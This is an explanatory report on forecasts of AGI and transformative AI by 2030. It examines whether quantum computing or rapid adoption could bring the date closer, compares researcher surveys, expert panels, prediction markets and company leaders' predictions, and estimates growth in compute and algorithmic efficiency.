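# Forecasts of transformative AI by 2030, and whether quantum computing and rapid AI adoption bring it closer

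## What "AI by 2030" means and how quantum computing and adoption entered the forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that does most or all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several heads of AI companies expect it by about 2030 or sooner, and 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* collects their statements. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said "powerful capabilities" were two to three years away. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, shortened his estimate from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to "probably 3–5 years away" a few months later. In a popular version of the forecast, quantum computing and rapid adoption could bring the date even closer. Quantum computing would supply calculating power that ordinary chips cannot, and adoption by people and firms brings in money for building stronger systems.

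### One forecaster, two dates

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Useful timelines give probabilities for different years. People usually quote the median, the year by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance. A median of 2030 therefore leaves even odds that the milestone comes later, perhaps decades later. For a group of forecasters, the median is usually the middle answer.

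The date also depends heavily on the milestone, because a machine could meet one definition of artificial general intelligence and still be years from meeting a stricter one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers eight definitions in current use. One requires systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A stricter one requires systems that match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills.

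Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives separate dates for two levels of AGI. According to Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* (2026), Legg puts a 50% chance on "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that reliably does the range of cognitive tasks an average person can, without failures that would surprise us in a person. He expects full AGI, which would match the whole range of human cognition, including major scientific breakthroughs, within roughly a decade. His forecast can therefore be quoted as either 2028 or the mid-2030s, depending on which level is meant.

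Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, so it is defined by impact rather than ability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when productivity or employment measurably shifts. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. Wording alone can also produce such a gap. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rohin Shah, who forecast transformative AI in *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, a 2020 discussion on the web forum LessWrong, changed his mind about which moment to date. He first leaned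 towards the end of a model's training and later switched to when the economic impact shows.

### Why computing power matters

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers, the weights. A large language model has billions of them or more. Training starts from random weights. The computer runs a passage of text through the network, and the network's output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A formula, the loss, gives a worse score the less probability went to the token that really came next. The computer then works backwards through the chain, using calculus, to find how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

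new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

It then repeats this with each new batch of text. As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion weights and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

The field calls this amount of calculation compute. More compute allows a larger network, more text or both, and the loss falls fairly regularly as compute grows. Sarma and colleagues count these regularities, called scaling laws, among the forecasting inputs that have predictive value. Scaling laws predict the loss well, but the abilities that will appear at a given loss are harder to predict. Anyone who thinks compute is the main thing separating today's AI from AGI therefore has to ask where the next few tenfold increases will come from, and quantum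 computing entered the forecasts as one possible source.

### The quantum claim and its sources

Cem Dilmegani, an analyst at the technology research firm AIMultiple, keeps a running review of AGI predictions. It reached a wide audience through Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026*, which presented quantum computing as a way past the limits of ordinary chips, on the grounds that quantum computers process calculations in parallel while ordinary computers, including the fastest supercomputers, must work in sequence. This is wrong about ordinary computers. The chips that train neural networks carry out thousands of multiplications at once, and a supercomputer consists of many processors working in parallel.

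The passage behind the news story offers less evidence than the story suggests. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, may be coming to an end. In that case, Dilmegani writes, quantum computing could help lower the cost of computing and could train neural networks efficiently, and "AI algorithms running on stable quantum computers have a chance to unlock the singularity". Dilmegani attributes this to no forecaster and cites no source for the training claim. The thousands of predictions in the review concern dates, and the experts did not count quantum computing as a reason for them, though the news story can give that impression. According to the review, surveyed researchers saw hardware cost, algorithms and work on training data as the biggest factors in AI progress.

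The same Live Science article presents a median as a deadline. It reported that a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers suggested AGI "by 2040 at the latest", but the survey's result was a 50% chance by 2047. The error seems to have started in the review, Dilmegani's *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, because its May 2025 version also gives 2040, without a probability. The current version has the correct figure.

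Tim Dettmers, a better-qualified source for the quantum claim, was a doctoral student in August 2020, working on how to run large neural networks across many chips. Dettmers posted a forecast in the LessWrong thread that started from the view that AGI is "physically impossible with classical computers", meaning ordinary ones. No one can build structures smaller than atoms, and a chip can shed only so much heat per unit of area. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so each chip added to a cluster helps less than the one before. Dettmers thought hardware could realistically improve capability by a further factor of 100, and networks designed to spread better over many chips could add another factor of 10 to 100, but that all this would fall far short of the brain. Dettmers wrote, "The only real possibility that I see is quantum computing."

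The forecast depended mainly on error correction, the technique for getting reliable results out of fragile quantum hardware. If the resources it required grew exponentially, Dettmers wrote, quantum computers would be interesting for chemistry and "useless for AI", and he thought the data at the time pointed that way. If they grew more slowly, quantum computers would overtake ordinary ones in 2035 and be far more powerful by 2037. These dates relied on Neven's law, the conjecture that quantum computers gain power at a doubly exponential rate. Even then, he warned, it might be impossible to feed data to such a machine fast enough. If quantum computers did not work out, he expected no AGI at all. His forecast therefore makes AGI depend on quantum computing and puts it no earlier than 2035, so it does not support the idea that AGI will come by 2030 or that quantum hardware will bring a 2030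 date forward.

Dettmers's forecast depended heavily on how he defined AGI. He required that it make no "silly" mistakes of a kind that a competent person would avoid. Under a looser definition, which allows blunders as long as the system solves problems better than people on average, he said he would roughly agree with Ethan Perez, another participant. Perez gave a 25% chance that AGI would come from scaling up and combining existing methods, between 2024 and 2037 with a median of 2029 for that scenario, and spread the remaining 75% over the rest of the century and beyond. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, a summary by one of the thread's organisers, puts his overall median at 2046. Perez's forecast does not mention quantum hardware. Dettmers therefore held, in the same comment, that AGI needs a quantum computer under his strict definition but might well arrive without one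 under the looser definition.

When another reader asked whether the brain uses quantum computing, forum user tim_dettmers answered that as far as he knew it does not, at least not in a way that would help it much. He attributed the brain's advantage to packing an enormous amount of calculation into a small space on about 20 watts. This is a significant concession, because it means human-level intelligence already exists without quantum computing. The remaining question is what engineers can manufacture, and estimates of that quickly become outdated.

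In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay of December 2025, Dettmers no longer mentions quantum computing. He still argues from physical limits, saying that the performance of AI chips for their cost peaked around 2018 and that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". His definition of AGI is also stricter than before, since it now includes physical work done by robots. Dan Fu, a researcher at the AI infrastructure company Together AI, replied within days, and he too discussed only ordinary chips. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argued that present chips are vastly underused and that designing software and hardware together more effectively could yield another factor of ten.

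Quantum computing has committed advocates among physicists, and Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, expect future advanced AI systems to draw on it. Popular discussion, though, often confuses quantum computing speeding up AI with AI speeding up quantum computing. Koetsier (2026), in *Quantum computing + AI + agents = AGI?*, interviews Mykola Maksymenko, co-founder of the quantum software company Haiqu, who describes AI agents reproducing in days a genomics result that had taken a research team about three years. In this example AI speeds up quantum research, but quantum computing would have to speed up AI to bring AGI closer.

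### What a quantum computer does with many answers at once

A bit in an ordinary computer is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a superposition, a combination of the two that physicists write as a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. The numbers a and b are called amplitudes. They can be negative or, more generally, complex, and the squares of their sizes add up to 1. Measuring the qubit ends the superposition and gives 0 with probability |a|² or 1 with probability |b|². Nobody can read a and b directly. A set of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings of 0s and 1s, so 50 qubits have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes, but measuring all 50 qubits gives only one 50-bit string.

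Real qubits are also prone to errors, because heat, stray fields and imperfect controls disturb them long before a useful calculation could finish. Error correction spreads the state of one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical qubits and repeatedly checks relations between them, such as whether two neighbours agree. These checks locate errors without revealing the stored state, which a direct measurement would destroy. One logical qubit may need hundreds of physical ones, so the qubit count in a press release is hard to interpret without knowing which kind was counted. A fault-tolerant quantum computer corrects errors well enough to run long calculations on logical qubits.

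A quantum computer can, in a sense, try every answer at once, but it can't simply read off the best one, as is popularly imagined. A programmer can put 20 qubits into an equal superposition of about a million candidate answers and run one calculation that marks the correct one. But a measurement at that point returns a single candidate at random, so the chance of getting the correct one is about one in a million, the same as guessing.

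The procedure can still work because amplitudes, unlike probabilities, can cancel. The smallest example uses one qubit and one operation, the Hadamard gate, which turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. If the gate is applied once to |0⟩, a measurement gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is applied twice with no measurement in between, the two paths that end in |1⟩ have amplitudes of +½ and −½, which cancel. The two paths that end in |0⟩ both have amplitudes of +½, which add up to 1, so a measurement always gives 0.

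A quantum algorithm arranges this on a large scale, so that the wrong answers cancel and the measurement is likely to give the right one. Because the right answer isn't known beforehand, the problem must have some structure that the algorithm can exploit. Factoring large numbers has such structure, and mathematicians found an algorithm that uses it in the 1990s. For a great many other problems, no known quantum algorithm offers a large gain. Dilmegani goes straight from the "evaluation of different states at the same time" to the efficient training of neural networks, without identifying an algorithm for that training.

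### Adoption, and the routes to an earlier date

Perez gave an early form of the argument from adoption in *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, in notes added to the forecast after feedback. Perez argued that as AI becomes "increasingly monetizable", companies and governments will have more reason to pay for laboratories, research grants and computing, each of which will speed up development. Another participant later moved their median from 2079 to around 2060, partly because it no longer seemed implausible that spending on AI development could pass 1% of GDP. Both arguments depend on increased spending. Wider use makes AI more capable only to the extent that it supplies data or funds the next model.

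Dettmers now gives adoption a different role. In his 2025 essay, he argues that AI's value comes from diffusion, the spread of the technology into everyday use by firms and people, and that the work of putting AI into practice limits diffusion more than capability does. This claim is about when the economy changes, and it could be correct whatever the date of AGI. Evidence of fast adoption therefore needs to be sorted by whether it bears on economic change or on the date of AGI.

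AGI might arrive by 2030 through several routes. The simplest is continued growth in ordinary computing, with more and better chips and more efficient algorithms. This route could fail if electricity, chip factories or money run short, or if scaling stops producing worthwhile gains. AI may also take over part of the research that produces the next AI, which would bring the date forward if it saves a lot of time and other bottlenecks don't cancel the savings. Revenue from wide use matters mainly because it funds these two routes, and it has to grow fast enough to cover their rapidly rising costs.

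The quantum route depends on more conditions. Someone must build a large enough fault-tolerant quantum computer before 2030, and someone must find an algorithm that lets it train or run useful neural networks faster than ordinary chips can. Loading the data and reading out the results must also take less time than the algorithm saves. The chance that all three conditions are met in time is no higher than the chance of the least likely one.

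## What forecasters say about 2030 and how they arrive at their dates

Most published dates for AGI are combined from people's judgements rather than built from separate estimates of chips, algorithms and revenue. An organiser asks people for a year or a probability and combines the answers with a formula. Forecasters who build explicit models disagree even more widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists median dates from such models that range from 2052 to beyond the year 3000. The model that gives 2052 compares AI training with the computing done by a human brain, and the one that gives a date beyond 3000 is based on how many research insights are still missing. The dates also depend heavily on the models' inputs. According to Sarma and colleagues, analysts who updated the brain comparison with recent trends got dates of around 2030.

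### Surveys of AI researchers

The dates of 2047 and 2116 come from the largest survey of AI researchers, which Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. They contacted people who had recently published at six leading AI venues and offered to pay them for taking part. About 15% responded, or 2,778 people. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without human help. Respondents had to consider only whether this was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

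Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half received the probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied a year for each. The other half received the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reaches 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047.

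So 2047 isn't quite the typical researcher's answer. If half the respondents gave 90% for some year and the other half gave 10%, the average would be 50% even though nobody answered 50%. A gamma curve also always reaches 100% eventually, so the method cannot represent the view that machines will never reach that level.

Both halves of the sample estimated the same thing, but the half that gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while the half that gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published figure falls between these dates because it combines both sets of answers.

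The wording of the milestone made an even larger difference. The date of 2116 comes from 774 respondents who estimated when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that someone could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their averaged curve does not reach 10% until 2037. The two dates should be close, because jobs consist of tasks and a machine that beats people at every task should be able to do every job.

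Both questions told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so Sarma and colleagues can't be right that the date for all occupations is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to two differences in the questionnaire. First, before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Second, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The same gap, of more than sixty years, appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't a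 fluke of one sample. Both 2047 and 2116 partly reflect how the questions were asked, which readers can't see when either date is quoted alone.

A low response rate could also distort the results if people with strong views about AI were more likely to answer. The survey team looked for such a bias and found none large enough to matter much. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. That is reassuring about bias but less so about the quality of the forecasts, because most answers came from people who know the technology well but had given little thought to the question. The survey is now three years old. Its 50% date moved from 2060 to 2047 between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, and researchers who answered in 2023 had not yet seen models trained to reason or agents that work on their own for hours.

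### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks the same people new questions every month, so it can track how their views change. The panel has 339 experts, whose early forecasts fell well short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, answer the same questions.

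Respondents to the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, were asked when AGI would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This definition is demanding, since falling short in a single occupation would delay the date.

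The panellists did not forecast when such a system will exist. They forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that it exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. The figure of 2050 therefore comes with a condition attached, and it can be removed with a multiplication:

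chance by a given year = 80% × chance by that year if it happens before 2100

This gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, passing 50% between 2050 and 2065. The calculation is approximate because it multiplies one group median by another, but it puts the chance experts give for 2030 well below 20%.

Asking about agreement gives a question about AGI a clear outcome, but it adds a delay. A panellist might expect AGI in 2035 and also expect colleagues to argue about it until 2040. An early wave of the survey asked a similar question, about what percentage of panellists would describe progress by the end of 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute reported the answers as the probability of each. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, objected that these are different quantities. A panellist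 who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 30% of colleagues to call it rapid, will answer 30% for rapid while giving it no chance. The institute revised its report, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

In the same wave, panellists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that runs up to the rise of humans. Experts gave on average a 24% chance that AI would rank with agriculture and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. The total of 35% is well above the 20% or so they gave AGI by 2039. An average can't be compared exactly with a median, but many panellists seem to think AI could transform society before it passes the institute's test for AGI. Their expectations of impact had also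 risen since the summer of 2025, more among superforecasters than among experts.

The eighth wave still contains the panel's most recent forecasts of AGI dates. Later in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covered catastrophes and cybercrime, and its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covered benefits.

### Platforms, markets and a small team

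On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time. The site scores forecasters when a question is settled and combines their current forecasts into a community prediction. TechBullion's April article *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports a community prediction of a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, from nearly 2,000 contributors. The median was about 2070 in 2020. According to Grace and colleagues, it was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025, so it is now two years later than it was in 2025.

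Metaculus can only score questions with checkable answers, so it has to replace "AGI" with a list of specific tests. Sarma and colleagues think this makes its dates earlier than those from surveys, because specific tests are easier to pass than a broad definition is to meet. They also point out that the community's good record comes from short-term, well-defined questions. On a question that may stay open until the 2030s or later, forecasters get their scores too late to learn from them.

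Prediction markets use money instead of scores. TechBullion reports that in January 2026, traders on the market Kalshi put the chance that OpenAI would achieve AGI by 2030 at 40%. A contract that pays a dollar if the event happens and trades at 40 cents implies a probability of roughly 40%. The price is a less accurate guide to probability when the contract settles further in the future, because a buyer's money is tied up until then. At 4% interest, even a certain dollar four years from now is worth only about 85 cents today. Few people trade such distant contracts, so one wealthy trader with a stake in AI companies could shift the price.

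Samotsvety is a small team with a strong record in forecasting competitions. Eight of its members updated their AGI forecast in January 2026. ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) reports the result as a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and 50% by 2041, but it is a weak source for these numbers and doesn't include the team's definition of AGI. If the numbers are right, the team's median has moved only two years since 2023, when it was 2043. Metaculus contributors moved their forecast by six years over about the same period.

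People who volunteer for AI forecasting surveys give much earlier dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. That is 17 years earlier than the median in the 2023 researcher survey, which asked about a similar milestone that also included physical work. Some of the difference reflects progress between the two surveys, and some surely reflects who chooses to take part in a survey about AI forecasting.

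### Company leaders

Company leaders choose which term to use, what date to give and when to make the forecast, and they usually don't give a probability. NDTV reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told the news site Axios in May 2026 that he expected AGI in 2029 or 2030. That is at the later end of the "3–5 years" he gave in January 2025. According to TechBullion, his view in April 2026 was that there was about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

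Other leaders expect more advanced AI sooner. At a summit in India in February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said AI could reach superintelligence within two years. Sarma and colleagues note that Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted at Davos in January that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, predicted AGI by the end of 2026 if xAI could expand its infrastructure fast enough. Altman's and Amodei's milestones are arguably harder to reach than ordinary AGI, so easier milestones don't explain the differences between leaders' forecasts.

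These people have a reason to name early dates, since a company that seems close to AGI can raise more money and attract better staff. Sarma and colleagues add that the evidence can become circular. Executives predict AGI soon, their companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars accordingly, and observers then cite the spending as independent evidence that AGI is near. The spending may show only that each company fears a rival will get there first.

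Still, incentives are a poor guide to how wrong a forecast is. Hassabis has much the same incentives as Amodei but names a later date. Lab leaders also see models months before the public does and know what the next training run will cost, while panel experts mostly don't. It makes more sense to check how each forecaster's earlier predictions turned out.

The table compares the dates. Very few forecasters give a probability for 2030 itself, so the last column shows the nearest figure where there is one.

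| Forecaster | Milestone | Asked or stated | Date | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in the survey by Grace and colleagues | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | October 2023 | 50% by 2047 | Not given; 10% by 2027 |
| AI researchers, same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | October 2023 | 50% by 2116 | Under 10% |
| Panel experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Most panellists agree that AI beats top professionals in all non-physical occupations | April–May 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 (80% likely) | Not given; about 20% by 2039 |
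| Panel superforecasters, same wave | Same | April–May 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 (80% likely) | Not given |
| Survey volunteers, AI Futures Project | AI better than humans at every cognitive task | Survey on 2025 | Median 2030 | About 50% |
| Metaculus, reported by TechBullion | The site's own tests for AGI | April 2026 | 50% by 2033 | Not given; 25% by 2029 |
| Kalshi, reported by TechBullion | OpenAI achieves AGI | January 2026 | None | 40% |
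| Samotsvety, reported by ABC Money | AGI, definition not reported | January 2026 | 50% by 2041 | Not given; 10% by 2026 |
| Hassabis, reported by NDTV | AGI | May 2026 | 2029 or 2030 | About 50% a month earlier |
| Altman, reported by NDTV | Superintelligence | February 2026 | By 2028 | Not given |
| Amodei, reported by Sarma and colleagues | Nobel-laureate level in several fields | January 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | Not given |
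| Musk, reported by TechBullion | AGI | January 2026 | End of 2026 | Not given |

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody has a track record on AGI, because no forecast of its arrival has come true. Sarma and colleagues treat this as the field's basic weakness. They cite an analysis of 95 historical predictions about AI, in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Forecasters in that collection tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were asked. Surveys of AI researchers don't follow this pattern, since their 50% date went from 45 years away in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

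The panel's experts have mostly underestimated the pace of progress on smaller milestones, where forecasts can be checked. In April 2026 the best AI models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half, with an 80% success rate. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing group METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was slightly below the experts' median, but most of the progress they expected by the end of the year had happened within 18 days.

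The panel had made a worse error a few months earlier, in a survey wave from late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that experts expected the best score on a hard coding benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

Company leaders have erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions by September, and only one was correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The sample is small, the predictions were chosen for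 the attention they drew, and some of the misses were close. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, says that reliable coding agents arrived in December 2025 and that, by Anthropic's own account, AI was writing 80% of the company's code by the middle of 2026. Musk's record is harder to defend. In 2024 he said AGI would probably come "next year, within two years", and he has since pushed the date back by about a year each year.

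Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders expect within six months tends to take six to 18 months. He derived it from small, measurable steps, so there is no particular reason to think it applies to Amodei's forecast of one to two years. If it did, multiplying that forecast by the same factor of one to three would give a date between 2027 and 2032. Todd is also not a neutral judge, since he wrote the 80,000 Hours article that argued in 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, although he rates his own forecasts as too slow.

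Superforecasters did better in an older test. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the short-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The two results are compatible if superforecasters do well on wars and epidemics, which past frequencies help predict, and badly on a technology that is changing faster than it used to.

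The boldest published scenarios were too fast. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* has AI surpassing people in 2027, concluded in February 2026 that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace it had expected and moved its dates back, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a similarly aggressive forecast in 2024. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, a forum post from June 2026, found that models had met his predictions for benchmarks, but that AI companies' revenue was well behind the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched, at about $60 billion on the most generous estimate for March 2026. The AI Futures Project reports that the volunteers whose median for human-level AI was 2030 got benchmarks about right for 2025 but underestimated revenue.

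Progress has been faster than most experts and superforecasters expected, and slower than the most excited people in the industry expected. The little evidence available suggests that people who forecast benchmarks well don't necessarily forecast AGI well, so these results are weak grounds for placing AGI between their dates, perhaps in the early 2030s. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Both groups did about equally well on the 2025 questions. The group with later dates scored slightly higher, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

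People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. Erdil's view can hold even if benchmark scores rise quickly, as long as they are a poor proxy for the ability to do whole jobs. Wiblin, who considers this one of the main open disagreements about AGI dates, points out that models are improving very fast at clean tasks that a computer can check but still struggle to run a shop or a café. An expert who underestimated progress on a coding benchmark may still be right about when AI will be able to run a café.

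Sarma and colleagues rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any specific date as a weak one. They trust the shift because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it, and they call these methods independent. But they also write that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them all to make the same errors. The forecasters certainly react to the same events. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer and former OpenAI researcher, said it would take a decade to make AI agents work. Two months later he tried the new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". If one product release can change views across the field, agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, though the release itself was real evidence too.

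Forecasts can also influence when transformative AI arrives. Early dates attract money and talented people, which may speed up development, and late dates can have the opposite effect.

Some forecasts will never be scored, because nobody has said what would count as correct. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the next 12 months in the *State of AI Report*, an annual review. The last was just "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his own predictions every year, and his rule is that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. Of the previous year's ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?") that "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

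## How far computing power and algorithms can grow by 2030

The plainest case for AGI by 2030 is that computing power and methods keep improving at something like their present speed. Forecasters combine the two in one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = operations used in training × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less calculation a model needs than an older method did for the same result. If researchers halve the operations needed to reach a given test score, a company can train as though it had twice as many chips. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because better training data also counts.

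### How fast effective compute is growing

The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. These figures cover only the final training run, so they can mislead in any one year. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though GPT-5's final run was smaller.

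Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. Companies often don't publish how much compute they used, and models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark, which makes it hard to compare models several years apart. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Ho's 2024 estimate was threefold, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, lists three estimates of between threefold and fourfold. Part of the gap arises because Ho's tenfold estimate covers the later stages of training, which the 2024 estimate left out.

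About four years remain until the end of 2030. At fivefold a year, training compute would grow by 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times. If the growth rate halves, each doubling takes twice as long, so compute would grow as much in four years as it now does in two, a factor of 25. The table does the same for algorithms, using a low and a high estimate, and multiplies the results.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Total gain by end of 2030 at present rates | Total gain if both rates halve |
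|---|---|---|
| 3× | 625 × 81 ≈ 50,000 | 25 × 9 = 225 |
| 10× | 625 × 10,000 ≈ 6 million | 25 × 100 = 2,500 |

For comparison, 80,000 Hours estimates a gain of about 300,000 times between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4, assuming algorithmic progress of roughly threefold a year. On the same assumption, present trends would produce a somewhat smaller gain by the end of 2030. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold a year, Ho's interval for algorithmic progress gives a total gain of between 10,000 and about 4 billion times.

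The table also treats the two rates as independent, and they probably aren't. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the inventions behind an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed key innovations from small models to measure what each had contributed, and could account for less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations in the literature added less than another tenfold. Much of the rest appeared only when they compared methods at different scales. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend holds up to 10²³ operations, the advantage exceeds 20,000-fold.

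That is a very big assumption, as Ho points out, because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations. But if it's even partly right, some of the measured progress in algorithms comes from larger training runs, and slower growth in hardware would slow algorithmic progress too. Ho also notes that models improved a lot in the year before the newsletter without much growth in training compute, which doesn't fit this explanation very well. Better data probably explains more of that improvement.

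### Todd's argument that 2030 is a turning point

Benjamin Todd argues in an article for 80,000 Hours that these growth rates can't last much beyond 2030, because both depend on inputs that have to grow exponentially. Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028. Using 100 times more compute than that would cost trillions. The number of researchers also has to grow, because each discovery makes the next one harder to find. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. If the field has to double its researchers every one to three years, it will run out of suitable people, probably starting in the early 2030s.

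Todd concludes that progress will slow unless AI earns enough to pay for its next round of training and does enough research to make up for the shortage of researchers. He expects the outcome to become clear between 2028 and 2032. Since a breakthrough is most likely while the inputs are growing fastest, the chance of reaching AGI in a given year should be highest around then and lower afterwards.

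This argument is about timing and doesn't show that the growth left before 2030 will be enough for AGI. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, forecasts that present trends will last until 2030 but adds that nobody knows how much more scaling AGI needs, or whether scaling can produce it at all. A reader could accept Todd's whole argument about bottlenecks and still think AGI is thirty years away.

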